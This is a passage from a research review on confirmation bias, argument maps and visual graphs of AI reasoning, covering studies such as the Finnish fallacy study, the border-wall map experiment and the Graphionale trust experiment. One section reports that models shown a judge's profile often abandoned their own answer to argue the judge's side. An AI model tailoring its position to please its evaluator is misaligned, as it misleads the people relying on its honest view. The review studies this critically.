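Past results conflict, partly because "careful thinking" covers several different things. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, measured many of them in the same 1,325 Finns. In a typical cognitive reflection question, tea doubles in strength every hour and is ready after six hours, and participants had to say when it was half that strength. The correct answer is five hours, though three is tempting. For need for cognition, participants rated how much they agreed that, for example, they prefer complex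 problems to simple ones. *Actively open-minded thinking* is a willingness to change one's views when the evidence changes, and people with little of it might agree that it is fine to ignore evidence against an established belief. In one scientific reasoning question, a researcher finds fewer endangered species in states with larger parks, and participants had to say whether this shows that enlarging parks would protect species.

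These measures were at most moderately correlated, and some pairs were almost uncorrelated. For example, someone who enjoys hard problems may still answer "three hours".

Participants then rated 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). On each topic, half the arguments supported the proposal and half opposed it. One argument opposed nuclear power on the grounds that splitting atoms is unnatural. Marin and colleagues asked everyone to be objective and judge only the quality of the justifications. People still gave an average of 2.63 to fallacies they agreed with and 1.98 to those they disagreed with.

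On average, attitudes explained 21.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, while thinking habits and scientific reasoning together explained 7.4 per cent. This comparison slightly favours attitudes because Marin and colleagues entered them into the analysis first, so any variation that both could explain equally well counted towards attitudes. The cognitive reflection and scientific reasoning tests were also short and not very reliable, which would make their effects look smaller than they are.

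Careful thinkers did show less bias. Marin and colleagues combined the measures that best predicted overall ratings into one score, and people with high scores gave lower ratings to fallacies they agreed with (r = −0.39). The link was much weaker for fallacies they disagreed with (r = −0.11), probably because nearly everyone had already marked those down and the scale had little room left below. The separate measures behaved quite differently:

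| Measure | Fallacies the reader agreed with | Fallacies the reader disagreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.13 | 0.04 |
| Need for cognition | about 0 | −0.10 |

Each figure is the change in ratings, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that measure when the others stay the same. A negative figure means harsher ratings, which were more accurate in this experiment. People with high cognitive reflection were harsher only on bad arguments for their own side. Open-minded people were harsher on both sides about equally. People who enjoyed thinking were harsher only on the other side's arguments, so the gap between their ratings of the two sides was, if anything, slightly wider.

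This is a good reason not to treat the measures as interchangeable. Experiments on argument maps have used the cognitive reflection test, while experiments on graphs of AI reasoning have used need for cognition, so a finding about "thoughtful readers" from one group of experiments may not hold in the other.

The experiment included 20 good arguments as filler, but the analysis covered only the 50 bad ones, so a reader who gave everything a low mark would look excellent. Some of the apparent skill of careful thinkers could therefore be general harshness. A study of formats should also analyse ratings of good arguments.

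The choice of bad arguments also matters when testing diagrams. People easily spotted personal attacks, which they rated 1.71 on average. They were more lenient towards slippery slopes (2.67) and towards arguments from ignorance (2.61), which treat a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. A diagram can't do much to expose a fallacy that nearly everyone sees in prose, so slippery slopes would make better test material than personal attacks.

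### Whether more thinking reduces bias

Careful and careless thinkers also differ in what they know and believe, so comparing them can't show what careful thinking itself does. The main experiments in *Reasoning about climate change* instead varied how much people could think. The researchers asked some Americans to remember a pattern of dots while reading each argument, and gave them 28 seconds to respond. Others read the same arguments with no time limit or memory task.

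When people had time to think, those who accepted climate change agreed less with arguments against it, by about 8 points in each of two experiments. Those who rejected climate change agreed more with those arguments, by 13 points in one experiment and 10 in the other. Among Republicans, too, those who accepted climate change agreed less with the arguments when they had more time, and those who rejected it agreed more.

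People had probably heard the arguments in favour of climate change before, which may be why extra time didn't affect their ratings of them. A further experiment with 4,733 people supports this explanation. The less familiar an argument was, the more time to think strengthened the link between people's ratings and their beliefs (r = −0.64 across the arguments). The researchers would have expected the opposite if people were using the extra time to defend treasured beliefs, since beliefs about familiar arguments should be stronger.

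The Finnish results suggest that better reasoners are less biased, not just better at defending their side, at least when the fault is visible in the argument. In the climate experiments, though, time to think moved people who rejected climate change further from the scientific consensus. The results may differ because of the arguments used. A reader can see that "unnatural" is a poor reason to oppose nuclear power without knowing anything about reactors. The climate arguments cited tree rings and temperature records, which readers couldn't check however long they had. All they could do was compare this evidence with their existing beliefs, which helps only if those beliefs are right.

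AI-written arguments often contain both circular reasoning and unsourced statistics. Telling judges to take their time may help them notice circular reasoning, but when they read an unsourced statistic, it could make opposing sides disagree more. A study that compares formats should therefore record reading time. If a diagram takes longer to read than prose, the extra thinking could change people's ratings even if the layout itself has no effect.

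### Arguments against what people care about most

Most experiments give all participants the same topics, many of which hardly matter to some of them. Political scientists avoided this problem by using GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. Participants described the political issue that mattered most to them, and GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against their position. Abortion, health care, guns, immigration and climate change accounted for just under half the answers, and the rest ranged from police reform to veterans' affairs.

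Participants read arguments for their position, arguments against it, or a mixture, and wrote their thoughts about each one. Crowd workers counted how many of these comments rejected or dismissed the argument. Among participants who read only supporting arguments, about 9 per cent of comments did so. The share was 8 percentage points higher among those who read a mixture and 16 points higher among those who read only opposing arguments.

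In another experiment, the researchers compared how people judged arguments about the issue most important to them and about one they cared less about. Opposing arguments raised the share of dismissive comments by 12 percentage points on the most important issue and by 5 on the other. Ratings of argument strength differed even more between the two issues. On a seven-point scale, people rated supporting arguments 2.7 points above opposing ones on the most important issue, but only about half a point above on the other. The size of the belief-consistency effect in a study may therefore depend heavily on whether its topics matter to participants, so researchers should ask about importance as well as stance.

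Although people made dismissive comments, their attitudes on the important issue didn't shift significantly in either direction. The seven-point attitude scale may have missed a move towards more extreme views, because 85 per cent of people had already chosen the top point before they read anything. To get round this, the researchers wrote new questions about how far people would go for their position, such as whether they would defend it in a live interview or lose a friend over it. In later experiments, fewer than 13 per cent of a comparison group reached the top of either new scale. Questions like these would be better for testing whether AI arguments harden opinions.

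GPT-3 is far behind current models, and its writing was not especially strong even then. When 200 people compared its arguments with human ones from the debating website Kialo, they preferred GPT-3's 45 per cent of the time. A current model might well persuade people whom GPT-3 did not, so this experiment can't show how persuasive AI is today. Its finding about people still holds. They can be scathing about an argument against a cherished view without holding that view more strongly afterwards, which is consistent with Kuhn and Lao's finding that polarization is uncommon. Kunda's coffee drinkers also showed that a dismissive comment doesn't prove a closed mind.

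### What a model does when it knows the judge

An experimenter can match arguments to readers' values, and so can the model that writes them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, examined whether models pick a side to suit the judge. They asked four models each question five times, using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when the question was reworded, which left 145 questions.

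Each model then read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it and chose a side to defend. In one dilemma, a model that put duty above revenge faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their own answer and took the judge's side, but they rarely did so without a description of the judge.

This is cruder than tailoring an argument to someone's values. The models changed what they argued for, and Carro and colleagues didn't measure whether they also chose different reasons for the same conclusion. But it would be enough to spoil an experiment on confirmation bias, because a reader may never see an opposing argument if the model knows what they believe and can choose its side. Researchers should assign the side, withhold the reader's profile from the model unless they are studying tailoring, and report what the model knew about the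 reader.

The debates are harder to interpret because the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to stay objective and not to play the character in the description. Models won more often when they defended their own belief. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler possibility is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. Companies train their chatbots in similar ways, so two models may well agree on a moral dilemma before either has argued about it. The judge tended to pick the same answer to a given question regardless of which model defended it, about 85 per cent of the time in debates and 78 per cent in consultancies. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part.

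When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments written by the same model on the same question, it usually judged those *against* that model's own belief to be clearer and more relevant. Another model judge showed the opposite preference, favouring arguments that matched the models' beliefs. No humans judged the arguments, so we can't tell which result would hold for people.

### Simulated judges

Recruiting 1,400 people by opinion is expensive, so it would be convenient if models could stand in for them. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four political experiments from 2013 to 2016, with 8,558 human participants in total. In one, people read arguments of varying strength about oil drilling and a bill for young immigrants, then gave their opinions. They followed their party's line only if they had read that the parties were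 deeply divided on the issue. Pate and colleagues gave the same materials to ten models and checked whether the models' average support rose and fell in the same conditions as people's did.

The best result for any model in any of the four experiments was 0.53, on a scale where 1 means that the conditions fall in exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship. Several results were below zero. The models were also less consistent than people. In both experiments that asked for ratings of the arguments, people's opinions closely followed the balance of their ratings (0.79 and 0.90 on the same scale), while the models' opinions followed their own ratings less closely.

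Refusals were another problem. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for Pate and colleagues to analyse their opinions in all four experiments, and one didn't answer often enough in any. For several models, the refusal rate depended on what the materials contained. If a model refuses more often after reading that the parties are divided, its remaining answers can't be compared fairly between conditions.

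Models were perhaps unlikely to match people's results without a character to play. In one of the original experiments, people were told that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and a model without a party has nothing to justify. Pate and colleagues therefore gave some models the demographic details of a realistic sample in one of the four experiments, but the results still didn't match people's. They acknowledge contrary evidence from Dash and colleagues (2025), who reported that models show human-like motivated reasoning when they play a character with, for example, a political affiliation. It isn't clear why the two results differ.

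Most of the ten models were small and cheap, and stronger ones are now available. But a stronger model won't necessarily simulate human judges better, because it has to make the same mistakes as people, under the same conditions. The only way to find out is to test people and models in the same experiment, as Rahman and colleagues did when they compared simulated judges with human judges who held mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19.

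## Prose or argument map for a political argument

Cullen and Sharma suspect that prose makes readers more biased. They compare following a moderately complicated argument in prose to playing chess in your head, because the reader has to remember the claims and work out which ones support which while still reading. This overloads working memory, which holds whatever people are currently thinking about, so readers put together a simpler version of the argument and judge that instead. They simplify it using quick, effortless shortcuts, which introduce bias. A reader who dislikes the conclusion may produce a weak version of the case for it and reject that without having considered what the author wrote. If a diagram organised the claims for her, she would need fewer shortcuts and should be less biased.

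Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) explain in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* how a diagram could help. In a long text, a claim and the reason for it may be pages apart, and people learn less when they have to keep switching their attention. A map puts related claims close together, gives all objections the same colour and shows how many steps separate a reason from the conclusion. In three experiments with psychology students, those who read or made argument maps remembered more of the argument straight afterwards than those who used text-based methods.

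Better memory needn't mean fairer judgement, though. The surprise memory test described earlier gave no sign that memory explains biased ratings.

### Turning prose into a map

Take this short argument:

> Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote. Some already pay income tax. They will also live with today's decisions for longer than most voters. Many would copy their parents' votes, but plenty of adults copy their husbands or wives, and those adults should keep the vote.

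The conclusion, which is the first sentence here, goes in a box at the top of the map. Political writers often leave the conclusion until the end or never state it explicitly.

The reasons go underneath. In the system Cullen, Fan and colleagues taught their students (*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, 2018), each reason sits under a green bracket labelled "because". Claims share a bracket if they support the conclusion only together, and get separate brackets if each supports it independently. For example, the claims that some sixteen-year-olds pay tax and that sixteen-year-olds will have to live with today's decisions for a long time get separate brackets, because the second would hold even if the first were false.

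Both reasons are incomplete. Paying tax is a reason to have the vote only if taxpayers should have it, a premise missing from the text. The mapmaker adds this premise in a box with a dashed border, under the same bracket as the claim about tax. Once written down, the premise looks doubtful, because foreign residents pay income tax too and most countries don't let them vote in national elections.

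Objections go under a red bracket labelled "however". The one about copying parents also has a missing premise, that people who would copy someone else's vote shouldn't have one. The author doesn't deny that teenagers would copy their parents. The point about husbands and wives is an objection to the missing premise, so it goes under that box. In outline, with the missing premises in italics, the map looks like this:

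- Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote.
  - because:
    - Some sixteen-year-olds pay income tax.
    - *Anyone who pays income tax should have the vote.*
  - because:
    - Sixteen-year-olds will live with today's decisions for longer than most voters.
    - *People who will live with a decision for that long should have a say in it.*
  - however:
    - Many sixteen-year-olds would copy their parents' votes.
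    - *People who would copy someone else's vote shouldn't have one.*
      - however:
        - Plenty of adults copy their husbands or wives, and they should keep the vote.

Mapping an argument involves interpreting it. Another mapmaker might have chosen the milder premise that paying tax gives people some claim to a vote, which would have made the argument look stronger. The map also contains three claims that the prose doesn't, so an experiment comparing the two would test the effect of extra content as well as layout. To test layout alone, the experimenter would need to add the missing premises to the prose.

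### The border-wall experiment

Cullen and Sharma matched the content of their two versions, so the map differed from the prose only in using colours, lines and shapes to show how the claims fitted together. They adapted the argument from Hrishikesh Joshi's essay in the magazine *Aeon*, "There's no moral difference between a wall and a migrant visa".

Cullen and Sharma's participants were North American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The site's users lean liberal, and the researchers wanted to see how people would react to an argument for something they were strongly inclined to reject.

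Participants first answered questions from Cullen and Sharma's scale about their feelings towards the other political side. For example, liberals said whether they would be happy if their child married a conservative, and conservatives answered the same question about a liberal. Participants also took a version of the cognitive reflection test and a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. Then they rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the wall, how morally bad people on the other side of the issue were, how confident they were in their own views, and how happy they felt about the idea of a wall.

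Cullen and Sharma then randomly gave each person either the prose or the map and told everyone that their bonus pay depended on a comprehension quiz. After the quiz, participants answered the four questions again.

Among people who read the prose, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did. Among people who saw the map, attitudes to the wall did not strongly predict this rating. Cullen and Sharma tested the interaction between format and attitude directly, and it was significant (F(1, 184) = 11.5, p = .001). Opponents who saw the map rated the argument's intelligence 0.63 standard deviations higher than opponents who read the prose (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 1.1).

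The map seemed to make more difference to people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test. Low-scoring supporters of the wall appeared especially biased when they read the prose (p = .008 for the interaction between format and score). Low-scoring opponents thought less badly of the wall's supporters if they saw the map than if they read the prose, by 0.87 standard deviations. The confidence interval is 0.20 to 1.53, about as wide as you would expect with 20 people in each group. High scorers showed no such difference. Cullen and Sharma suggest that their habit of questioning their first reactions already protects them.

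Opinions hardly changed. On the seven-point scale, opponents' support for the wall rose by 0.28 points after the map and 0.06 after the prose, and the confidence interval for the difference just touches zero. Their happiness about the wall rose by 0.21 points after the map and fell by 0.12 after the prose. Before asking again, Cullen and Sharma told both groups that they were interested in whether the argument had affected participants' views. This may have led some people to report a change, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups.

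We would expect small changes from this argument, even with ideal readers. For example, someone who also objects to visas has no reason to start liking walls.

### The jumbled map

To test whether opponents rated the mapped argument higher only because diagrams look clever, Cullen and Sharma moved the claims around the map without regard to their logical relations. The rearranged map looked much like the original but contained no argument.

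With this jumbled map, the gap between the two sides returned. Opponents of the wall rated the argument's intelligence 3.6 out of 7 on average, and supporters rated it 4.8, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations (p = .004). Readers of the jumbled map and readers of the prose didn't differ significantly on any measure.

This is good evidence against the idea that coloured boxes impress people whatever is in them. The original map is also unlikely to have worked just by splitting the text into short pieces, because the jumbled map did that too.

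But a reader who tried to follow the jumbled map would soon have noticed that it was out of order, so testing it is no substitute for testing a tidy map of a bad argument. For example, someone might argue that a wall would cut crime because crime fell in a town that built one. A tidy map of that argument would have every box in the right place, even though the inference is poor.

Cullen and Sharma also report no direct comparison between the real map and the jumbled one. The real map differed significantly from prose and the jumbled map didn't, but that doesn't establish that the two maps differed from each other.

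The ratings of the jumbled map are odd. Supporters of the wall gave it 4.8 out of 7 even though it contained no argument, and neither side rated it significantly differently from a real argument in prose. Perhaps prose readers took in so little of the argument's structure that removing it made no difference, as the hypothesis would predict. Or perhaps people who are asked how intelligent an argument is mostly rate its individual claims and conclusion, in which case the rating is a poor measure of how well they judge reasoning.

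### How much weight the result can bear

The experiment used only one argument, which favoured the wall. Without an argument against the wall, it can't show how much of the gap in the prose ratings came from belief and how much from supporters being more generous raters. It also can't show whether a map would make opponents more critical of weak arguments for their own side.

The study was also small. Its analysis covered about 188 people, or 47 in each of the four groups if they were equal in size. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study of this size can reliably detect a difference between two gaps only if that difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. The entire gap with the jumbled map was 0.64. If the gap with prose was about that size, a map that removed all of it would have had only about a 60 per cent chance of producing a significant result.

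Cullen and Sharma's result was significant, but the true effect is probably smaller than it suggests. Significant results from small studies tend to be exaggerated, because only a large estimate can reach significance. If the four groups were equal in size, an F of 11.5 means that the map reduced the gap by about one standard deviation, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. A reduction that large is more than the whole gap seen with the jumbled map, so it could mean that opponents of the wall found the mapped argument *more* intelligent than supporters did, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

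The same rough calculation suggests that only about two-thirds of the reduction came from opponents, whose ratings were 0.63 standard deviations higher with the map. The rest would have come from supporters rating the map lower than the prose. That fits the hypothesis, since supporters who read prose may well overrate an argument they like. But for someone who wants opponents to give an argument a fairer hearing, the relevant figure is 0.63.

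Cullen and Sharma say they analysed four questions, each as a final rating and as a change from the first rating. Their predictors were the format, cognitive reflection, political polarization and the products of these. If they included every product, they ran 32 tests of whether the map had an effect, and one or two should have been significant by chance. The rating of the argument's intelligence isn't one of those four questions, and the main result depends on people's attitudes to the wall, not on their polarization scores. Still, a p-value of .001 would be significant even after a strict correction for 32 tests. The results for cognitive reflection, with p-values of .008 and .03, would not, so they are best treated as ideas to test in another study.

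Even if the map did reduce bias, the experiment can't show that it did so by relieving working memory. That hypothesis implies that people who saw the map should have done better on the quiz, but Cullen and Sharma don't report whether they did. They planned an experiment in which some readers would also have an extra mental load. If the hypothesis is right, the load should reduce or eliminate the difference between map and prose.

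The climate experiments described earlier used this kind of load, and their results fit the hypothesis poorly, because people relied more on their existing beliefs when they had time and attention to think. Easier wording also did not help the readers in Scharrer and colleagues' study with claims they disagreed with.

The kind of argument may explain the conflict. Readers couldn't check the evidence in the climate arguments, but Joshi's argument rests mainly on a comparison between walls and visas, which anyone can examine without looking anything up. If so, maps should help much more with arguments that readers can assess by reasoning alone than with arguments that depend on unfamiliar facts.

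AI-written political arguments often contain both kinds of material. They can also be long, and if prose does overload working memory, maps should help readers of long arguments the most. But a map puts an invented statistic in the same kind of box as a real one. Cullen and Sharma's experiment used only one argument, written by a human, so it doesn't show whether people would be more likely to question an invented statistic in a map than in a paragraph.

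Cullen and Sharma called the study a pilot and said they would first repeat it with a variety of arguments. Their report, *Short report on initial political polarization/argument visualization study* (Sharma and Cullen, 2018), has been on the philosophy archive PhilArchive since September 2018, and the abstract there still describes the work as initial research. No full paper or replication seems to have appeared in the eight years since.

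### Other visual aids

Other researchers have tried simpler ways of making contrary evidence visible. In *A Crowdsourced Study of Visual Strategies for Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, Chuanromanee and Metoyer asked 540 college graduates on Mechanical Turk to play an editor at a publishing house. Half evaluated the statement that a book proposal was strong, and half the statement that it was weak. They saw eight pieces of evidence, for example, that the writer had a devoted social media following or that critics found the writer's earlier books boring. Then they picked and ranked the most useful pieces.

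The researchers had scored how well each item supported the statement, from 1 to 7, and the eight scores averaged 4. A selection averaging more than 4 therefore favoured the statement. Everyone saw the scores, either as text alone or with one of five visual aids:

| Format | Average support of the chosen evidence | p-value against text |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.90 | |
| Refuting evidence highlighted | 4.54 | 0.01 |
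| Slider showing which way the selection leaned | 4.66 | 0.11 |
| Radar chart | 4.74 | 0.28 |
| Colour for every score | 4.77 | 0.39 |
| Small bar beside each item | 5.04 | 0.35 |

Highlighting the refuting evidence removed about 40 per cent of the lean towards the statement. It was the only aid that differed significantly from text, and its p-value of 0.01 is only borderline given five comparisons. The small bars may have slightly increased the lean. Turning information into a picture doesn't seem to be enough, and the aid that worked best pointed people to the evidence they were likely to neglect. An argument map that showed objections in red might have some of the same effect, but only if the argument included objections.

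Participants in this experiment had no opinion about the book until the researchers gave them a statement to evaluate, unlike people who have opposed a border wall for years. Chuanromanee and Metoyer acknowledge this limitation. They based their design on a 2008 experiment on intelligence analysis by Cook and Smallman, who also gave participants the hypothesis. In that experiment, arranging evidence along a horizontal axis by how well it supported the hypothesis reduced bias but didn't eliminate it.

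Colour may also help readers notice that a text is one-sided. Palomino and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, each made up of four short arguments, and asked which was more biased. People could recognise an extreme imbalance but needed some help with subtler ones. The task was easiest when they labelled each argument as for or against and the label determined its colour. They had to think about each argument's side before it changed colour, so the benefit may have come from the labelling.

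*Argument Mapper* (Wright, Sheffield and Santosa, 2017) describes a more elaborate tool, software that intelligence analysts use to map hypotheses and evidence. Analysts rate each piece of evidence for credibility and for relevance to the hypothesis, and the software takes the lower rating as the strength of that evidence. A hypothesis gets the strength of its weakest piece of evidence if it needs all of them to be true, or of its strongest if any one would be enough.

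Wright and colleagues claim that the tool reduces cognitive biases, but their evaluation didn't measure bias. Sixteen analysts used it to argue about what happened to the aviator Amelia Earhart. In a questionnaire afterwards, all of them said it was easy to use and 15 expected it to be useful. The software calculates consistently, but the analyst still chooses the ratings. Someone who dislikes a hypothesis can weaken the whole case for it by rating one necessary piece of evidence as barely credible. A colleague could at least see on the map which rating was responsible, which would be much harder in a written report.

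### Reading a map and learning to make one

Participants in the border-wall experiment looked at a map someone else had made, but most of the enthusiasm for argument mapping comes from teaching, where students make their own. In *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, van Gelder (2015) reasons that mapping should help because arguments are complex and visualization generally helps our brains cope with complexity.

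Cullen, Fan and colleagues tested a 12-week course for first-year students at Princeton University. In class, small groups mapped passages from philosophical works such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", while three instructors went round the room. The students also mapped new passages every week for homework, revised their maps after getting help, and received detailed written comments. Instructors rarely explained the readings because they wanted the students to work out the arguments themselves.

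Students took a logical reasoning test from the American law school admissions exam before and after the course. The 105 students on the course got an average of 2.6 more questions right the second time, while 56 other first-year students improved by 0.5 (d = 0.71, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The test uses written passages rather than diagrams, so the students on the course had become better at analysing prose.

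The comparison group was not randomly chosen, although many of its members had wanted to take the course and didn't get a place. It also began with slightly higher scores, and adjusting for this cuts the course's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. A bigger problem is that the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments, while students on the course practised for at least ten hours a week and got individual feedback. The students on the course might have improved just as much by writing numbered lists of premises instead of drawing maps. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the teaching, and they point out that other recent studies of mapping courses found only slight improvements on the same kind of test.

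The researchers didn't measure confirmation bias either. A student who can lay out Thomson's argument accurately may be fairer to arguments she dislikes, or may just be quicker to find their weak points. Making a map also leaves room for bias that reading one doesn't, because the mapmaker has to supply the missing premises and could easily choose a reasonable one for an argument she likes and a silly one for an argument she doesn't. On the Princeton course, an instructor would have corrected the silly one. Van Gelder regards the shortage of people who can make such corrections as a key obstacle to teaching argument mapping more widely.

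## Text or graph for an AI model's reasoning

Van Gelder complained that too few people can correct an argument map. Language models can now draw a map for any answer they give, and usually nobody checks the map before the reader sees it.

### From an answer to a graph

Graphionale, the system that Wang and colleagues built, sends two requests to the language model GPT-5.4. The first contains a question, an answer, and instructions to map the argument that leads from the question to the answer, with one claim in each box and as few boxes as possible.

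Solving a multiple-choice puzzle often means eliminating options. Suppose one option in the earlier puzzle about the park is "between 5am and 6am". The man was walking to the Statue of Liberty then, so the graph links this fact to the option as an objection. The graph also links the rejected option to the final answer as an objection, because they can't both be true. An objection to an objection counts in favour of the conclusion, as with the husbands and wives in the map about voting.

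The second request shortens the text. A claim's subject and object each get two to four keywords, and claims that don't fit this pattern get a label of at most six words. The instructions forbid vague labels such as "rule analysis", so people can follow the graph without opening every box. Readers can also expand or collapse the branches that support or oppose a claim.

These features came from feedback from ten people at the researchers' institution who tried an early version with whole sentences in the boxes. One said that it still required reading a lot of text, and another found it exhausting to drag a large diagram around the screen. One suggested a limit of three or four layers, with three to five boxes in each.

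The system receives the answer first and then builds a graph to support it, even if the answer is wrong. That is fine for someone who wants to present an argument, but it would mislead a reader who took the graph for a record of how the model reached its answer.

The alternative, used in *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is to extract a graph from reasoning that a model has already written. The extraction can introduce errors. Graduate students compared 30 extracted steps with the original text, with three students checking each step. They judged that the text fully supported the step in 64 per cent of these checks, partly supported it in 32 per cent, and didn't support it in 3 per cent. The extracting model rarely made things up, but it paraphrased and sometimes combined several sentences into one claim, so readers who want the first model's exact wording still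 need the text.

### Flaws in the generated graphs

Before testing Graphionale on readers, Wang and colleagues had two people examine 180 of its graphs, 120 supporting correct answers and 60 supporting wrong ones. Only five had a structural fault, in each case too many links. Among the graphs for correct answers, 13 per cent contained unnecessary steps and 8 per cent included claims about small visual details that nobody could reliably check.

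The graphs for wrong answers had more serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of wrong-answer graphs | What it would look like in the park puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 17% | The graph leaves out the park's closing time |
| False evidence | 43% | The graph puts the man at a museum when he was free |
| Wrong inference | 50% | The times are all correct, but the graph rules out the wrong one |

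The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some graphs had more than one flaw. False evidence was especially common in puzzles about shapes, and wrong inferences in puzzles about words. Graphs for correct answers had almost none of these flaws.

The researchers refined their instructions to the model as they found problems, and these figures are for the final version. The examiners also seem to have known which answers were wrong, since one of their criteria was whether a graph for a wrong answer revealed its flaw. A mistake is easier to find when you know there is one, so the check shows that the mistakes were visible, but not that an ordinary reader would spot them.

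### The Graphionale experiment

Wang and colleagues tested this with 204 Americans recruited through Prolific. About half saw rationales as graphs and the rest as text. Within each group, about half worked on verbal puzzles, such as finding the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The others worked on visual puzzles, in which they had to complete a pattern of shapes.

Each participant did 15 puzzles, ten of them hard. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, read a rationale, and then kept or changed their answer. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer. Participants earned a bonus if they got more than 70 per cent of the puzzles right.

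Both formats came from the same map. The text had headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot reply, so the graph wasn't being compared with a solid block of prose. But the graph also had shortened claims and branches that people could open and close, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of these features.

The researchers calculated four measures. The last column gives the scores of an imaginary participant who accepts eight of the ten correct rationales and three of the five wrong ones. She rejects the other two wrong rationales and finds the right answer to one of those two puzzles.

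| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Wrong rationales followed, out of all wrong ones | 3/5 = 60% |
| Under-trust | Correct rationales rejected, out of all correct ones | 2/10 = 20% |
| Appropriate trust | Correct rationales accepted plus wrong ones rejected, out of all rationales | 10/15 = 67% |
| Error correction | Wrong rationales rejected in favour of the right answer, out of all wrong ones | 1/5 = 20% |

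The graph's effect depended on the kind of puzzle. These are the differences between graph and text, in percentage points:

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14 | about +11 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | +19 |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | −17 |
| Error correction | +13 | −23 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the paper's interaction coefficients, and Wang and colleagues don't report them as significant. The reversal between verbal and visual puzzles was significant on all four measures. The evidence that graphs helped with verbal puzzles is weaker, with p-values of .033 for over-trust and .040 for error correction.

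On verbal puzzles, over-trust fell far more than under-trust rose, so the graph didn't just make people suspicious of everything. But correct rationales outnumbered wrong ones by two to one, so even a small rise in under-trust cancelled much of the benefit, and appropriate trust barely improved. If a model were right nine times in ten and the rise in under-trust were real, people would judge slightly fewer rationales correctly with the graph than with text. The graph might still be better for someone checking an AI system for dangerous mistakes, because missing one could do far more harm than rejecting a few good answers.

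The graph helped most clearly on hard verbal puzzles, where it cut over-trust by 20 points and raised error correction by 18 (p = .002 for both). Wang and colleagues conclude that graphs help only when the reasoning is demanding. But each person saw only one wrong rationale for an easy puzzle, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit there.

The researchers suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding on the visual puzzles. People did spend less time on each puzzle with the graph (28 seconds) than with text (37 seconds). But a false sense of understanding should mainly make people accept bad rationales, and the clearer change was that they rejected more good ones.

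The researchers offer another explanation that fits better. Checking a claim about a pattern of shapes requires looking at the shapes, and a graph of short verbal labels draws attention away from them. Participants asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves. A rationale drawn on top of the puzzle might work well, so the result is a warning only about abstract graphs of visual reasoning.

### What people liked

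People preferred the format that helped them less. On verbal puzzles, those who saw graphs were 0.76 points less satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who saw text, and they found the rationales harder to work through. On visual puzzles, where graphs did harm, those who saw them were 0.74 points more satisfied and rated the rationales more helpful, even though they again found them harder to work through.

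People may have disliked the graphs partly because they caught the model's mistakes. Among people who used graphs for verbal puzzles, 23 per cent linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was accurate, compared with 6 per cent for visual puzzles. One participant stopped trusting the AI after noticing an error. That could be a reasonable reaction to a model that was wrong a third of the time, but it would lower the graph's rating even when the graph had helped people notice the mistake.

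Some people also complained about the number of branches. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a different visual tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning, and its users similarly complained about dense links between steps. They still rated the tool highly for helping them find errors, but given the Graphionale results, those ratings are weak evidence that the tool helped.

### Readers who enjoy thinking

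Wang and colleagues also measured need for cognition with four questions. On verbal puzzles, the graph cut over-trust by about 20 points among people with high scores and made no reliable difference among people with low scores. The researchers think a graph helps only readers who are willing to work through it.

With the graph, people who scored high on need for cognition also became more likely to reject correct rationales. Across both kinds of puzzle, the coefficients imply that for each standard deviation a person scored above average, the graph lowered over-trust by about 14 more points and raised under-trust by about 7 more. There were twice as many correct rationales as wrong ones, so these effects cancel out. This is consistent with the finding that need for cognition did not significantly influence how the graph affected appropriate trust.

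Someone who enjoys thinking may look for faults in every box, and will sometimes find one that isn't there. In Marin and colleagues' Finnish study, people with a high need for cognition were harsher only on fallacies they disagreed with. If they read a graph of a political argument the same way, it could help them attack the other side without making them more critical of their own. The puzzles couldn't test this because nobody had a side to defend. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis of need for cognition as exploratory, so another study would need to confirm it.

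### Graphs of arithmetic

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also compared text with a graph in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to school arithmetic problems and to name the faulty step if they found one. Some students saw plain text, and the others saw an interactive format that used text, computer-style code or a graph. All three interactive formats had colour-coded numbers, a summary of the problem and controls for moving through the solution.

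| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
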